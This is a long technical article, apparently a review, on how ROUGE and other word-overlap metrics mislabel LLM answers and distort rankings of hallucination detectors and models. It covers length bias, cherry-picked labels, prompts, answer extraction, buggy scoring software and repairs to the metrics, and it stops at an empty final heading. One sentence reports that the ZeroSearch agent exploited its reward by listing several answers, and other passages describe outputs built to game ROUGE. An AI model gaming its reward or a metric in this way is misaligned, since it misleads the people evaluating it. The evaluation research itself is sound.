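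Another experiment in the paper supports the appendix. When the researchers reworded 1,000 TriviaQA questions to make them vaguer, Mistral's accuracy fell from 66% to 56% and its answers became longer. A hard or unclear question can therefore make an answer both longer and more likely to be wrong. In that case, the answer is long because the model had difficulty with the question, and shortening it afterwards would not make it correct.

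So a detector that responds to length may be detecting a real link between length and error. A fair test has to credit it for that link without rewarding it for ROUGE's bias against long answers. ROUGE labels mix the two effects, so the AUROC doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Choosing labels that suit a detector

Because the labels affect the ranking, a researcher can also make a detector look better by choosing which labels to use. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) call this "correctness-hacking" and try it themselves. They first ranked the detection methods using the average over several LLM judges. Then, for each method, they picked the labelling metric and settings that made it look best. The table shows how often some of the methods finished in the top three.

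| Method | Average of judges | Most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |

The detectors and answers were the same in both columns. The experiment shows that such a choice could mislead readers, but not that anyone has made it to mislead them.

An ordinary robustness check can show how much the results depend on the cut-off. *Semantic Density* (2024), which introduced a detector of that name, used the 0.3 rule and then repeated the test with cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. The new detector led at every cut-off, and as the cut-off rose, its AUROC generally increased while most rivals' scores fell. The researchers took this as a sign that stricter checking would favour their method even more. But a higher cut-off also limits answer length more tightly, so the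 trend could partly reflect how each detector responds to long answers.

Judges don't remove this problem entirely. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04 when a single judge supplied the labels. Small differences between detectors in a single-judge comparison, such as the 0.02 between semantic entropy and the best length-based measure for Llama, may therefore mean little. Santilli and colleagues add that if the same language model is both the judge and part of the detector, its mistakes could favour that detector, just as ROUGE's mistakes favour detectors that respond to length.

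Some researchers avoid the labelling problem by choosing tasks with unambiguous answers. *MCQA-Eval* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions, and Ielanskyi and colleagues included programming tasks, where they could check answers by running tests. But a detector that works on such tasks may not work on free-form answers.

Other studies keep free-form answers and control for length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched hallucinated and correct answers on length before comparing detectors. Length alone then had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.53. A detector that still does well on matched answers must be using something other than length, but matching also means that detectors get no credit for picking up the real link between length and error.

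*The First Token Knows* (2026) kept all the answers and used statistics to separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness. Its detector measures how confident the model is when it starts its answer, and this confidence was lower for longer answers. On one question set, the correlation between confidence and length almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for correctness, so the detector had been responding to errors rather than length. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the three models, which the researchers list as a limitation.

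## Can prompts, post-processing or scoring settings solve the problem?

Most of ROUGE's labelling errors occurred because the reference was a word or two long and the model wrote a sentence. The obvious remedy is to make their lengths match. If the reference is "1813" and the model writes only a year, the right year scores 1.00 and any other scores 0, so overlap is nearly the same as correctness.

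Santilli and colleagues give a historical reason to expect worked examples in the prompt to help. Researchers first used overlap metrics on question-answering systems trained on the same dataset, so the systems had learned to write answers that looked like the references. A chat model that sees only the question has had no such training. Worked examples can partly restore that resemblance, though Santilli and colleagues doubt that they remove the underlying weakness.

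### Adding examples to the prompt

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues gave both models two prompts, both asking for an answer "as briefly as possible". The few-shot prompt added five worked examples with very short answers ("Paris", "William Shakespeare", "100", "Seven" and "Cheetah"). The table shows how many answers were correct under each prompt according to ROUGE (with the 0.3 cut-off) and according to the LLM judge. Refusals count as wrong. In each cell, the first figure is for the zero-shot prompt and the second is for the few-shot prompt.

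| Question set | Model | Correct by ROUGE | Correct by judge | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Mistral | 7.8% → 20.9% | 39.0% → 35.8% | 72 → 117 |
| NQ-Open | Llama | 24.2% → 28.1% | 43.2% → 29.2% | 139 → 692 |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 5.8% → 16.0% | 25.3% → 22.6% | 116 → 230 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 20.2% → 22.0% | 25.0% → 18.3% | 447 → 924 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 29.0% → 53.8% | 64.8% → 69.7% | 2 → 11 |
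| TriviaQA | Llama | 58.8% → 63.7% | 71.1% → 69.4% | 39 → 95 |

ROUGE-based accuracy rose in all six rows, and judged accuracy fell in five of them. On NQ-Open, Mistral's ROUGE-based accuracy nearly tripled while its judged accuracy fell slightly. A developer choosing a prompt for Llama by ROUGE would have picked the one that lowered judged accuracy by 14 points.

The gap between ROUGE and the judge did narrow, as expected. For Llama on NQ-Open, it shrank from 19 points to about one, but mostly because accuracy as scored by the judge fell. Out of 3,610 questions, Llama refused 553 more than before and got about 505 fewer right. Refusals could explain the whole loss only if Llama had previously answered about nine in ten of those extra refused questions correctly, but its overall accuracy had been 43%. The examples therefore probably led to more wrong answers as well.

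Only Mistral on TriviaQA improved on both measures. Its ROUGE-based accuracy rose 25 points but its judged accuracy rose only five, so most of the apparent improvement came from the format of the answers.

On SQuAD, the few-shot prompt produced the opposite error. ROUGE accepted more of Llama's answers than the judge did, so it must have accepted some that the judge rejected, as it did with "23 episodes".

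Still, ROUGE labelled individual answers better when the prompt included examples. The judge agreed with 87% of the hallucination labels that ROUGE gave Llama's answers, up from 73% without examples, and with 74% for Mistral, up from 63%. But ROUGE also missed slightly more of the hallucinations that the judge found.

Adding examples to the prompt affected the ranking of hallucination detectors differently for Llama and Mistral. With the zero-shot prompt and ROUGE labels, answer length beat every detector on Llama's answers, with an AUROC of 0.790. With examples, its AUROC fell to 0.692, close to its 0.671 on judge labels, and Perplexity came first on both sets of labels. For Mistral, length still came first on ROUGE labels, at 0.865 compared with 0.693 on judge labels. Janiak and colleagues warn that some of the improvement with examples may come from "better format matching".

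### Asking for shorter answers

A simpler remedy is to ask the model for short answers. Janiak and colleagues tried four instructions with Mistral, keeping the few-shot setting. Their table gives no unit for length.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Mean length, correct answers | Mean length, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "as briefly as possible" | 0.697 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| Answer "in few words" | 0.698 | 28.7 | 60.3 |
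| Answer the question | 0.634 | 104.2 | 140.7 |
| Answer in detail | 0.604 | 196.9 | 197.1 |

The paper argues against relying on prompts because models "frequently disregarded explicit brevity instructions". The cited appendix lists the prompts but doesn't count how often models failed to follow them. The table supports only a weaker claim, since asking for brevity cut the average length of Mistral's correct answers by more than two-thirds.

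The request for brevity worked unevenly, though. When Mistral had to answer as briefly as possible, a quarter of its wrong answers had lengths above 89, while three-quarters of its correct ones were under 37. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the model follows the instruction more reliably when it is confident. If so, asking for brevity strengthens the link between length and error instead of removing it, which helps a detector that responds to length. The zero-shot results are better evidence for the paper's complaint, because that prompt also asked for brevity and ROUGE still accepted only a fifth as many of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as the judge did.

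Accuracy also changed with the instruction, by about six points between the brief answers and the ordinary ones. A prompt that makes answers easier to score may therefore change how many are right. The drop for detailed answers is harder to interpret because some may have been cut off before they gave the answer. Half of them had lengths between about 180 and 213, and such a narrow range suggests a limit on output.

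Prompt wording can also change how models rank. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 versions of the prompt for each test and ranked the models under each version. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the rankings from word-level F1 had an average correlation of 0.59 with one another, compared with 0.87 for rankings from an LLM judge. (The paper's text gives 0.40 for F1, but its table gives 0.59.) Both figures are rough because only four models were ranked, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

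Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely a product of rigid scoring, but their human annotators also found some real sensitivity. When one model answered 50 NarrativeQA questions under 12 prompts, the annotators' verdict was the same under every prompt for 66% of the questions. For the rest, the wording of the prompt affected whether the answer was right.

### Cleaning up the text

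Post-processing edits a model's output before scoring, without changing the model. The mildest form is normalisation, which removes differences that don't affect the meaning. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for using small language models as agents, converts short answers to lower case and strips punctuation, articles and extra spaces before looking for an exact match, so "The Thames." matches "Thames".

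If that fails, *EffGen* accepts any answer within two single-character edits of the reference. This allows for misspellings, but the rule as written also accepts "23" for "24", "1831" for "1813" and "Iran" for "Iraq". *EffGen* uses a separate rule for its numerical tests, but short factual answers can also be numbers.

Normalisation can't do much about different wording. Removing common words from every text turns the reference "The novel was published in 1813" into "novel published 1813". The true answer "It came out in 1813" becomes "came 1813" and scores 0.40. The false answer becomes "novel published 1831" and still scores higher, at 0.67.

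Mathematics is the exception, because a program can calculate whether two expressions are equal but not whether "elevation" and "relief" mean the same feature of a map. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used algebra software to simplify each answer and check whether it equalled the reference. Model rankings were then as stable across prompts as with an LLM judge, at 0.96 for both.

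Truncation removes padding by keeping only the first line, sentence or few words. It helps when a model answers and then keeps writing, as the model in *Semantic Uncertainty* did when it invented further questions. But it works only if the answer comes first. Cutting "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" to its first five words removes the year. Models that reason before answering put the answer last, so the program would have to keep the end of the text instead.

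Deleting repeated sentences would remove the copies used in the repetition test from *The Illusion of Progress*, because they were exact. It wouldn't catch "It came out in 1813, when the novel was published", which says the same thing twice in different words. Deleting repeated words would catch more repetition but would damage names such as "Duran Duran".

### Extracting the answer

A more ambitious approach is to have the model end with a fixed phrase followed by its answer, such as "Final answer: 1813". A program then finds the phrase and scores only the text after it.

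*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 models and 15 tasks. In four of the tasks, the models had to find answers in a passage, and ROUGE-L graded the extracted text with a default cut-off of 0.5. The researchers compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy according to a large language model, which had agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. They divided the difference into points lost because the extraction program found no answer and points lost because ROUGE-L misgraded the answer it found. The table shows the results for some of the models.

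| Model | Total error in accuracy (points) | From failed extraction | From ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | −21.0 | −4.0 | −17.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −20.2 | 0.0 | −20.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | −29.7 | 0.0 | −29.7 |

Extraction almost never failed for the Gemma and Qwen models, yet ROUGE-L understated their accuracy by 12 to 31 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues explain that models often followed the format but wrote too much after the marker. So extraction did not solve the length problem. It also distorted the ranking of models with perfect formatting. Among the 36 models, Qwen-3 4B rose seven places on these tasks and Qwen-3 8B fell seven.

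Better extraction alone would not have helped much. Using a small trained judge only where extraction had failed raised the share of answers graded correctly from 73.0% to 75.2%. Using the judge for every answer raised that share to 89.2%.

Extraction also makes errors, and they vary with the model and the dataset. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.1% of answers to a set of school arithmetic problems were unreadable. On MATH, most failures occurred because the model left out the box meant to mark its final answer. *ABCD* (2026) used a rule that worked on more than 95% of most models' outputs but only 70–80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because these models left out spaces. For *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), researchers had to rework their extraction for Korean, after which it failed on fewer than 15%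 of each model's answers.

*SEPAL* (2026) found during development that its rule for yes-or-no questions missed answers such as "A: Yes", so some right answers would have counted as unreadable without a correction. It corrected the rule, re-scored every affected output, and now stores the version of the extraction program with each result.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested how far the choice of rule for extracting answers can change a ranking, using five rules and five reasoning models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A strict rule that matched phrases such as "answer is X" put the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters ahead of the 32-billion and 14-billion versions. A looser form of the same rule reversed the order. A third rule took the last single capital letter in the output as the answer, and in one case that letter was the "C" from a unit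 of measurement. No single rule was best for all five models.

Jo and colleagues instead show the model its own reasoning again, followed by the word "Answer:", and score the short reply. This raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each model, and the largest Qwen model ranked first. Some of the gain could come from the model changing its answer, which they acknowledge can happen. But when they checked 300 disagreements between the new reply and the extracted answer by hand, the new reply matched the conclusion of the reasoning far more often.

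Researchers must also decide how to score a response when no answer can be extracted from it. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts these responses as wrong, on the grounds that following instructions is part of the task. *ABCD* picks an answer at random. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) excluded them, which removed 17% of responses on average, including some whose content was correct. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 60 are right, 23 are wrong and 17 are unreadable. Its accuracy is 60% if the unreadable responses count as wrong, about 62% if a program guesses among ten options, and 72% if they are excluded.

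A language model can do the extraction more reliably. In a check of 100 outputs, *LogicSkills* (2026) found its language-model extractor 98–99% accurate on logic problems. But a team that pays for a language model to read every answer could have it grade the answers too. Using it only to prepare text for ROUGE loses much of the metric's cost advantage and does not fix its matching errors.

### Tuning the cut-off

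Changing the cut-off is the easiest remedy. Santilli and colleagues compared the labels at each cut-off with human judgments and found that the best cut-off varied with the dataset and the length of the answers. A bad cut-off could give nearly every answer the same label. Finding a good one therefore requires a sample of human judgments for each dataset and model, and a new sample if the prompt changes the length of the answers.

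Switching from F1 to recall works better. With ROUGE-L recall and a cut-off of 1.0, an answer passes if it contains every word of the reference in the right order, whatever else it contains. This accepts the long sentence about Jane Austen and rejects "23 episodes". No F1 cut-off could do both. In Santilli and colleagues' comparison, only the two kinds of language-model judge agreed with people better than recall did.

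The drawback is that "It was 1811, 1812 or 1813" also passes, and Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by listing several answers. The search agent in *ZeroSearch* learned to do much the same when its reward allowed it.

*The Illusion of Progress* dismisses careful prompts and dataset-specific post-processing as "marginal improvements" that often don't scale. "Marginal" is too harsh for prompts, because the detector rankings agreed well for Llama once it was given examples. The paper's experiments don't test post-processing. The objection about scale is stronger, because each fix depends on the form of the references, how the model tends to answer, or both, so someone has to check it again whenever either changes.

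### Settings and software

The same answers can get different ROUGE scores depending on the program that computes them and its settings. ROUGE has many options, including stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that "published" matches "publishing". *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that computed ROUGE and found that only 5% listed their settings. Only 20% gave enough information, in the paper or its code, for someone else to repeat the scoring.

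Grusky contrasts the 20% with replication rates in other sciences, such as 39% in psychology. The comparison is loose, because the psychology figure is the share of studies whose results held up when researchers reran the study, while Grusky only asked whether a reader could repeat the calculation.

Grusky measured the effect of the settings by scoring one set of summaries in several ways. The summaries were the first three sentences of each CNN/DailyMail article, a common baseline called Lead-3. The table gives the change from standard F1 scores, in points out of 100.

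| Change in scoring | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Remove common words | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Ignore sentence breaks | none | none | −11.17 |
| Split sentences at every full stop | none | none | −3.44 |
| Set β to 1.2 instead of 1 | +1.33 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
| Report recall as if it were F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| *For comparison: average difference among the top five systems* | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

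Sentence breaks matter because the original program computes ROUGE-L for a summary sentence by sentence, so they shouldn't affect a one-sentence answer. The other settings in the table can also change the scores of short answers, though Grusky tested only news summaries.

Stemming alone raises scores by about three times the average difference among the leading systems, and some published scores use it while others don't. According to Grusky, the SimCLS team used stemming and the BART team did not. In Mu and Lim's comparison, as elsewhere, SimCLS leads BART by 2.5 points on ROUGE-1. If stemming raised BART's score as much as it raised Lead-3's, that lead would shrink by about two-thirds.

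Faulty software also makes scores harder to interpret. Grusky compared 17 packages with Lin's original program on about 13,000 summaries and found errors in all but one. Of the papers that named a package, 76% named a faulty one. Most papers didn't name one, so Grusky's estimate that more than 2,000 papers used nonstandard software assumes that these papers chose similar packages to those that did. The counts also don't distinguish large errors from small ones. One package counted as faulty scored every summary correctly and only added random noise to the averages.

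One error affected question answering directly. A Microsoft package popular for image captions and reading comprehension sets β to 1.2 in ROUGE-L, which Grusky traced to a programmer confusing two options of the original program. The change favours recall, so it raises the score of an answer that is longer than its reference and lowers the score of a shorter one. For example, an answer with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.67 goes from 0.50 to 0.52.

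Grusky also used a faulty package to turn Lead-3 into an apparent record-breaker, named Rogue-3:

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3, scored correctly | 40.34 | 17.55 | 36.58 |
| BRIO, the best real system in the comparison | 47.78 | 23.55 | 44.57 |
| Rogue-3 (Lead-3, scored with the faulty package) | 73.89 | 55.80 | 73.89 |

The summaries in the first and last rows are the same. The main text credits a "careful choice of configuration", but according to an appendix, the package's default settings were enough. The package treats every character as a word, and any two English texts share most of their letters. Scored this way, "The novel was published in 1831" would get a perfect ROUGE-1 against the sentence with the right year, because 1831 and 1813 contain the same digits.

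Summarisation researchers would be suspicious of a ROUGE-1 score of 74, but not of an extra 1.7 points from stemming, because a gain of that size is well within the range of ordinary published improvements.

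## Can word-overlap metrics be repaired, and what are they still good for?

Correct software and published settings make ROUGE scores comparable, but they don't change what ROUGE counts. Researchers have therefore also tried to repair the metric itself by counting different units, correcting for length, adding reference texts and checking grammar. These repairs prevent only some of the tricks that raise scores without improving answers.

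### Precision, longer runs and common words

Recall ignores words that don't match, so reporting precision beside it exposes the summaries that Sjöbergh built by chaining common word pairs. But a chain can still have high precision, such as the invented one about the minister, which scores 1.00.

Matching longer n-grams reduces lucky matches, but honest writers also rarely use a reference's exact phrasing. Human-written summaries score only 1 to 2% on four-word sequences, which makes it hard to tell a good summary from a bad one. This repair fails altogether for short answers, since a reference such as "1813" contains no pair of words to match.

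*Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE* (Graham, 2015) tested these choices on entries from the 2004 summarisation contest. The 192 versions combine eight ways of counting matches with stemming on or off, common words kept or removed, precision, recall or F1, and the mean or median of a system's scores. Graham correlated each version with a human score that averaged content coverage and language quality. The table shows some results, all for mean scores without stemming.

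| Metric | Recall, common words kept | Recall, removed | Precision, common words kept | Precision, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.470 | 0.604 | 0.720 | 0.704 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.416 | 0.601 | 0.686 | 0.700 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.757 | 0.783 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.781 |
| ROUGE-4 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.762 | 0.758 |

Removing common words helped most with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L recall, the versions that gain most from chance matches. With other versions, it made little difference or made the metric worse. Precision almost always did at least as well as recall, and precision versions made up 52.5% of those that no other version significantly outperformed.

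ROUGE-4, which counts shared four-word runs, did well here despite its low scores, because the mean adds up rare matches over many summaries. Its correlation fell to about 0.30 when common words were removed and the median replaced the mean, probably because the typical summary then shared no four-word run with its references and scored zero.

### Correcting for length

When systems write at different lengths, Sun and colleagues correct for this by dividing each system's F1 by the F1 of randomly chosen sentences of the same total length. In their data, the 82-word extractive summaries would score about 1.38 (0.409 ÷ 0.296, using the random score at 85 words). The versions compressed to 43 words would move ahead, with a score of 1.48 (0.362 ÷ 0.245).

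This correction removes only the advantage that random text would also get from its length. The correction would not catch Mu and Lim's fragments, because a network selected their words to match the reference. It could also be unfair to long summaries, which Sun and colleagues' crowd workers found more informative. It would be unstable for answers of a few words, because the random score would often be at or near zero.

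### More references and credit for synonyms

Adding a second reference can raise the score of a good text that differs from the first. *References Matter* (2025) measured how much the choice of reference affects ROUGE by scoring human summaries against other human summaries of the same document. On 100 news articles with 11 references each, the human summaries averaged only 28.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. For a typical article, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries were about 35 points apart on ROUGE-1, compared with less than 20 points for summaries by different machine systems. The comparison is rough because the human summaries were scored against slightly different sets of references.

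The researchers then ranked the systems using one randomly chosen reference per article and repeated this with other choices. The ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly or moderately with one another. With ROUGE scores based on the best match among several references, it took five to ten references to get rankings as stable as BERTScore's with one. Averaging the ROUGE scores over the references gave more stable rankings than using the best match.

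Averaging a response's scores across all references, instead of taking the best match, makes it harder to gain by imitating one reference closely. But averaging suits summaries better than factual answers, because the references for a factual question are often alternative correct answers. If a question accepts "relief" or "elevation", the answer "elevation" scores 1.00 by best match and 0.50 by average. Neither method helps with an answer that copies the usual phrasing but gets the fact wrong.

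METEOR, which credits synonyms, ranked systems consistently even with a single reference, and *References Matter* suggests it as an inexpensive compromise. Crediting synonyms can raise a true answer's score without lowering a false one's. If ROUGE-1 accepted "came" as a match for "published" and "it" for "novel", the true answer "It came out in 1813" would rise from 0.36 to 0.73 against the reference "The novel was published in 1813". The false answer "The novel was published in 1831" would still score 0.83.

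Mu and Lim's fragments also scored well on METEOR. Later variants of ROUGE change other parts of the comparison. *WIDAR* (2022), for example, uses the input document as well as the reference. Any score that uses the input document needs a safeguard against copying, because copied text matches the document perfectly.

### Checking the grammar

None of these repairs requires a text to be readable. Mu and Lim therefore suggest checking grammar before scoring, and tried two checks on summaries of 100 articles. The first, a parse check, compares a summary's grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb, with those in the reference, and a higher score is better. The second uses a program that corrects grammatical errors, and a lower score is better.

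| System | Parse check (higher is better) | Error check (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 0.131 | 1.73 |
| Bottom-Up | 0.145 | 1.88 |
| PNBERT | 0.179 | 2.15 |
| T5 | 0.198 | 1.59 |
| BART | 0.170 | 2.07 |
| SimCLS | 0.202 | 2.17 |
| Fragments with symbols in front | 0.168 | 2.64 |

The error check correctly ranked the attack last. But it also ranked SimCLS last among the real systems, even though SimCLS had the best ROUGE scores of them, and ranked the much older pointer-generator second. The parse check rated the attack above two real systems and gave it nearly the same score as BART. Mu and Lim acknowledge that such checks may increase disagreement with human judges.

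The attack was also easy to detect, possibly because its string of symbols added to the errors. Fluent sentences with false content can pass both checks. A strict grammar check could also reject good answers to short factual questions, such as "1813", because they are not full sentences.

### Recall for short answers

Dropping precision helps when the reference is short and the answer is long. Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, tested this on 1,200 answers from four language models, which had received passages that included the relevant one. At least two people judged each answer, and they found 961 correct. The table shows how well different measures correlated with the human verdicts.

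| Measure | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.46 |
| Word-level F1 | 0.47 |
| METEOR | 0.48 |
| Whole reference appears word for word | 0.53 |
| Word-level recall | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.67 |

Recall nearly matched the weaker judge, while METEOR's synonym matching barely helped. Of 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% had scored badly because they were more elaborate than the reference, which recall does not penalize. Recall gave wrong answers a higher average score than F1 did (0.23 compared with 0.10), but it raised the average for correct answers by much more (0.85 compared with 0.45).

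The choice of metric also changed which system looked best. On a dataset of questions from Google searches, FiD, which was trained on it, scored 53.9 on F1, while Llama-2, a chat model, scored 9.8. A reader who saw only those scores would have concluded that Llama-2 could hardly answer the questions. But Llama-2 had the higher recall, at 59.3 to FiD's 54.5.

Partial recall still isn't a safe basis for labeling a single answer correct. The false answer "The novel was published in 1831" has a recall of 0.83 against the full-sentence reference. Requiring a recall of 1 rejects it, and Santilli and colleagues found that using this stricter label made rankings of hallucination detectors more consistent with those from language-model judges. They still prefer judges, partly because recall gives noisier results. They also note that factors other than length can distort the labels. For instance, unusual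 words might reduce both a model's confidence in its answer and the answer's overlap with the reference.

An answer that lists several years would still pass. Other recall measures still in use have the same loophole. For example, *Cite Pretrain* (2025) scores questions with several short answers by checking whether each accepted answer appears in the output, without penalizing wrong answers that appear alongside them.

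A stricter scorer can penalize extra answers. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) does this in its main accuracy score, which counts separate points instead of words. But it also reports recall, because its references sometimes omit relevant information and an extra point may be correct. Adlakha and colleagues found the same problem with questions that ask for a list, such as the states in the north-eastern US, when each reference names only one item. A scorer that rejects every list would mark a complete answer to such a question wrong.

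They also propose checking the extra words with K-Precision, the share of an answer's words that appear in the passage supplied to the model. It correlated at 0.50 with human judgements of whether the passage supported the answer, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4. An F1 score against the passage had a slightly negative correlation, because it penalizes an answer for leaving out most of the passage.

K-Precision penalizes invented years but not years that appear in the passage, and it gives copied text a perfect score. If the passage contains the reference answer, a model that returns the whole passage would score 1.00 on both recall and K-Precision. Preventing that would again require a length limit or a measure of relevance.

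### How often ROUGE agrees with people about systems

Despite these weaknesses, ROUGE has often ranked systems much as people do. Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization*, studied NIST contests from 2008 to 2011. Each year's contest had 43 to 58 automatic systems and 44 to 48 topics, with four references per topic. The organisers cut all summaries to a set length.

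The researchers checked, for every pair of systems, whether ROUGE and the human assessors scored the same one higher. ROUGE-2 recall agreed with the Pyramid score for 89% of pairs. Pyramid measures how much of the references' content a summary covers, giving more weight to facts that several reference writers included. ROUGE-2 recall agreed with responsiveness, a rating of how well the summary met the reader's stated need, for 83% of pairs. In less than 0.5% of pairs, both methods found a statistically significant difference but in opposite directions.

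Much of this success came from easy comparisons between good and bad systems. When two systems' ROUGE-2 scores differed by less than 0.013, the higher-scoring system was the worse one about half the time. When they differed by more than 0.04, the higher-scoring system was always better. In Grusky's later comparison, the average gap among the five leading summarisers was 0.0018. The datasets and settings differ, so the thresholds may not carry over exactly, but published improvements are often far smaller than the differences at which ROUGE was reliable.

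A repair that improves one use of ROUGE can damage another. In 2011, a variant called ROUGE-BE, which matches grammatically related words, agreed with Pyramid significantly better than ROUGE-2 did. But it was right in only about 46% of comparisons between a machine and a human writer, where plain ROUGE-1 did much better.

How well a metric agrees with people also depends on what they are asked to judge. Graham found that BLEU correlated at 0.944 with human scores for coverage, 0.642 with scores for language quality and 0.797 with the average of the two. The best version of ROUGE correlated with that average at 0.786 and the worst at 0.293. Re-scoring 12 published systems with the best version moved the fourth-place system to first and the second-place system to seventh.

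Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, repeated the exercise with 25 newer systems, 11 that copied sentences from the article and 14 that wrote their own. The researchers broke the reference summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles into short facts, about ten per reference, and crowd workers marked which facts each machine summary contained. ROUGE-2 recall ranked the systems significantly better than any other metric tested, including several that compare meaning. This held both for the 14 systems that wrote their own sentences and for all 25 together.

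However, when Bhandari and colleagues looked only at the best few systems in the mixture, no metric still correlated with human scores, though ROUGE-2 still did among the best systems that wrote their own sentences. Callison-Burch and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used BLEU to compare different kinds of translation system. The human score in the Bhandari study also counted only the reference's facts, so it could not show whether ROUGE scores fall when a summary is clumsily written or contains invented details.

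### Ranking systems and grading single answers

A metric that scores single answers badly can still rank systems well, because random errors mostly cancel when scores are averaged over many answers. Suppose system A should score 0.05 higher than system B, and ROUGE adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every answer's score. On a single question, ROUGE scores A higher about 57% of the time. Over 100 questions, A's average ROUGE score is higher about 96% of the time.

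A hallucination label lacks this advantage. It also depends on a cut-off that has to work for every question, while a ranking depends only on the difference between two averages.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all favor the same system. If B, the worse system, learns a habit that adds 0.10 to all its ROUGE scores, A scores higher on 43% of single questions, but A's average over 100 questions is higher only 4% of the time, so a larger test makes the wrong conclusion more certain.

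But ranking systems is sometimes harder for metrics than comparing individual summaries. Bhandari and colleagues found that, for the systems that copied sentences, most metrics agreed with people better when comparing summaries of the same article than when comparing the systems' average scores. A metric's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on the other.

### Why honest systems are a poor test

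A metric's correlation with human ratings depends on which systems are in the sample. Suppose five systems have ROUGE ranks of 1 to 5, where 5 is best, and people rank them in the same order. The rank correlation is 1.00. Now add a sixth system that games the metric, so it gets the best ROUGE score and the worst human rating. The correlation falls to 0.14, although the metric hasn't changed.

Graham's data show how a metric's fault can go unnoticed when the metric is tested only on systems that aren't gaming it. In the 2004 contest, almost every summary's language rating was at least as high as its coverage score. Because practically no summaries combined good coverage with bad writing, a metric could fail to measure writing quality and still match human ratings. Mu and Lim's fragments are the kind of text missing from that sample.

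Mu and Lim note that early summarisers mostly selected whole sentences from the source, which kept their output fluent regardless of what ROUGE measured. Once systems began to write their own sentences, fluency was no longer assured. Mu and Lim suggest that researchers may have kept trusting ROUGE for whole systems because they assumed that few could consistently produce bad text with high scores, an assumption the old correlations could not test.

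### Do the old correlations hold for modern models?

The recent evidence is mixed. *References Matter* collected summaries of 48 documents in 12 genres from four language models released in 2024, and three students rated them. The overlap metrics correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings of individual summaries, and extra references didn't help. The newer metrics tested did poorly too. The students rated the models' summaries about as highly as the human references, and sometimes higher. When a system writes as well as the people who wrote the references, greater similarity to a reference no longer means better writing.

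*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 metrics with human ratings on seven datasets. ROUGE-L had a moderate correlation of 0.55 on one news collection, although the abstract describes overlap metrics as having "weak or negative correlation". Overlap metrics did much worse on long documents, and BLEU's correlation with accuracy on scientific papers was −0.61. In the patent summaries, models that copied long phrases got high ROUGE scores but low ratings for clarity. Most of the systems were older, and the study focuses on evaluation without references, so its results may not be comparable with those of the other studies.

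Results for other kinds of text vary just as much. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, ROUGE correlated at 0.68 with blind human grades on 45 solutions, 15 of them by language models. Its correlation with an LLM judge's grades for machine-written solutions was 0.69, 0.52 and 0.25 on three collections. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of research on describing computer code, found that BLEU and ROUGE often correlate weakly with people's preferences.

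*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reviewed studies of many metrics and found that the studies often report no correlation with human judgement, or inconsistent correlations. It adds that the studies use different tasks, statistics and standards of human judgement, so some of the disagreement may come from their methods. LLM judges did better in one comparison it cites, but their correlations were still low to moderate.

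### Where an overlap score is still useful

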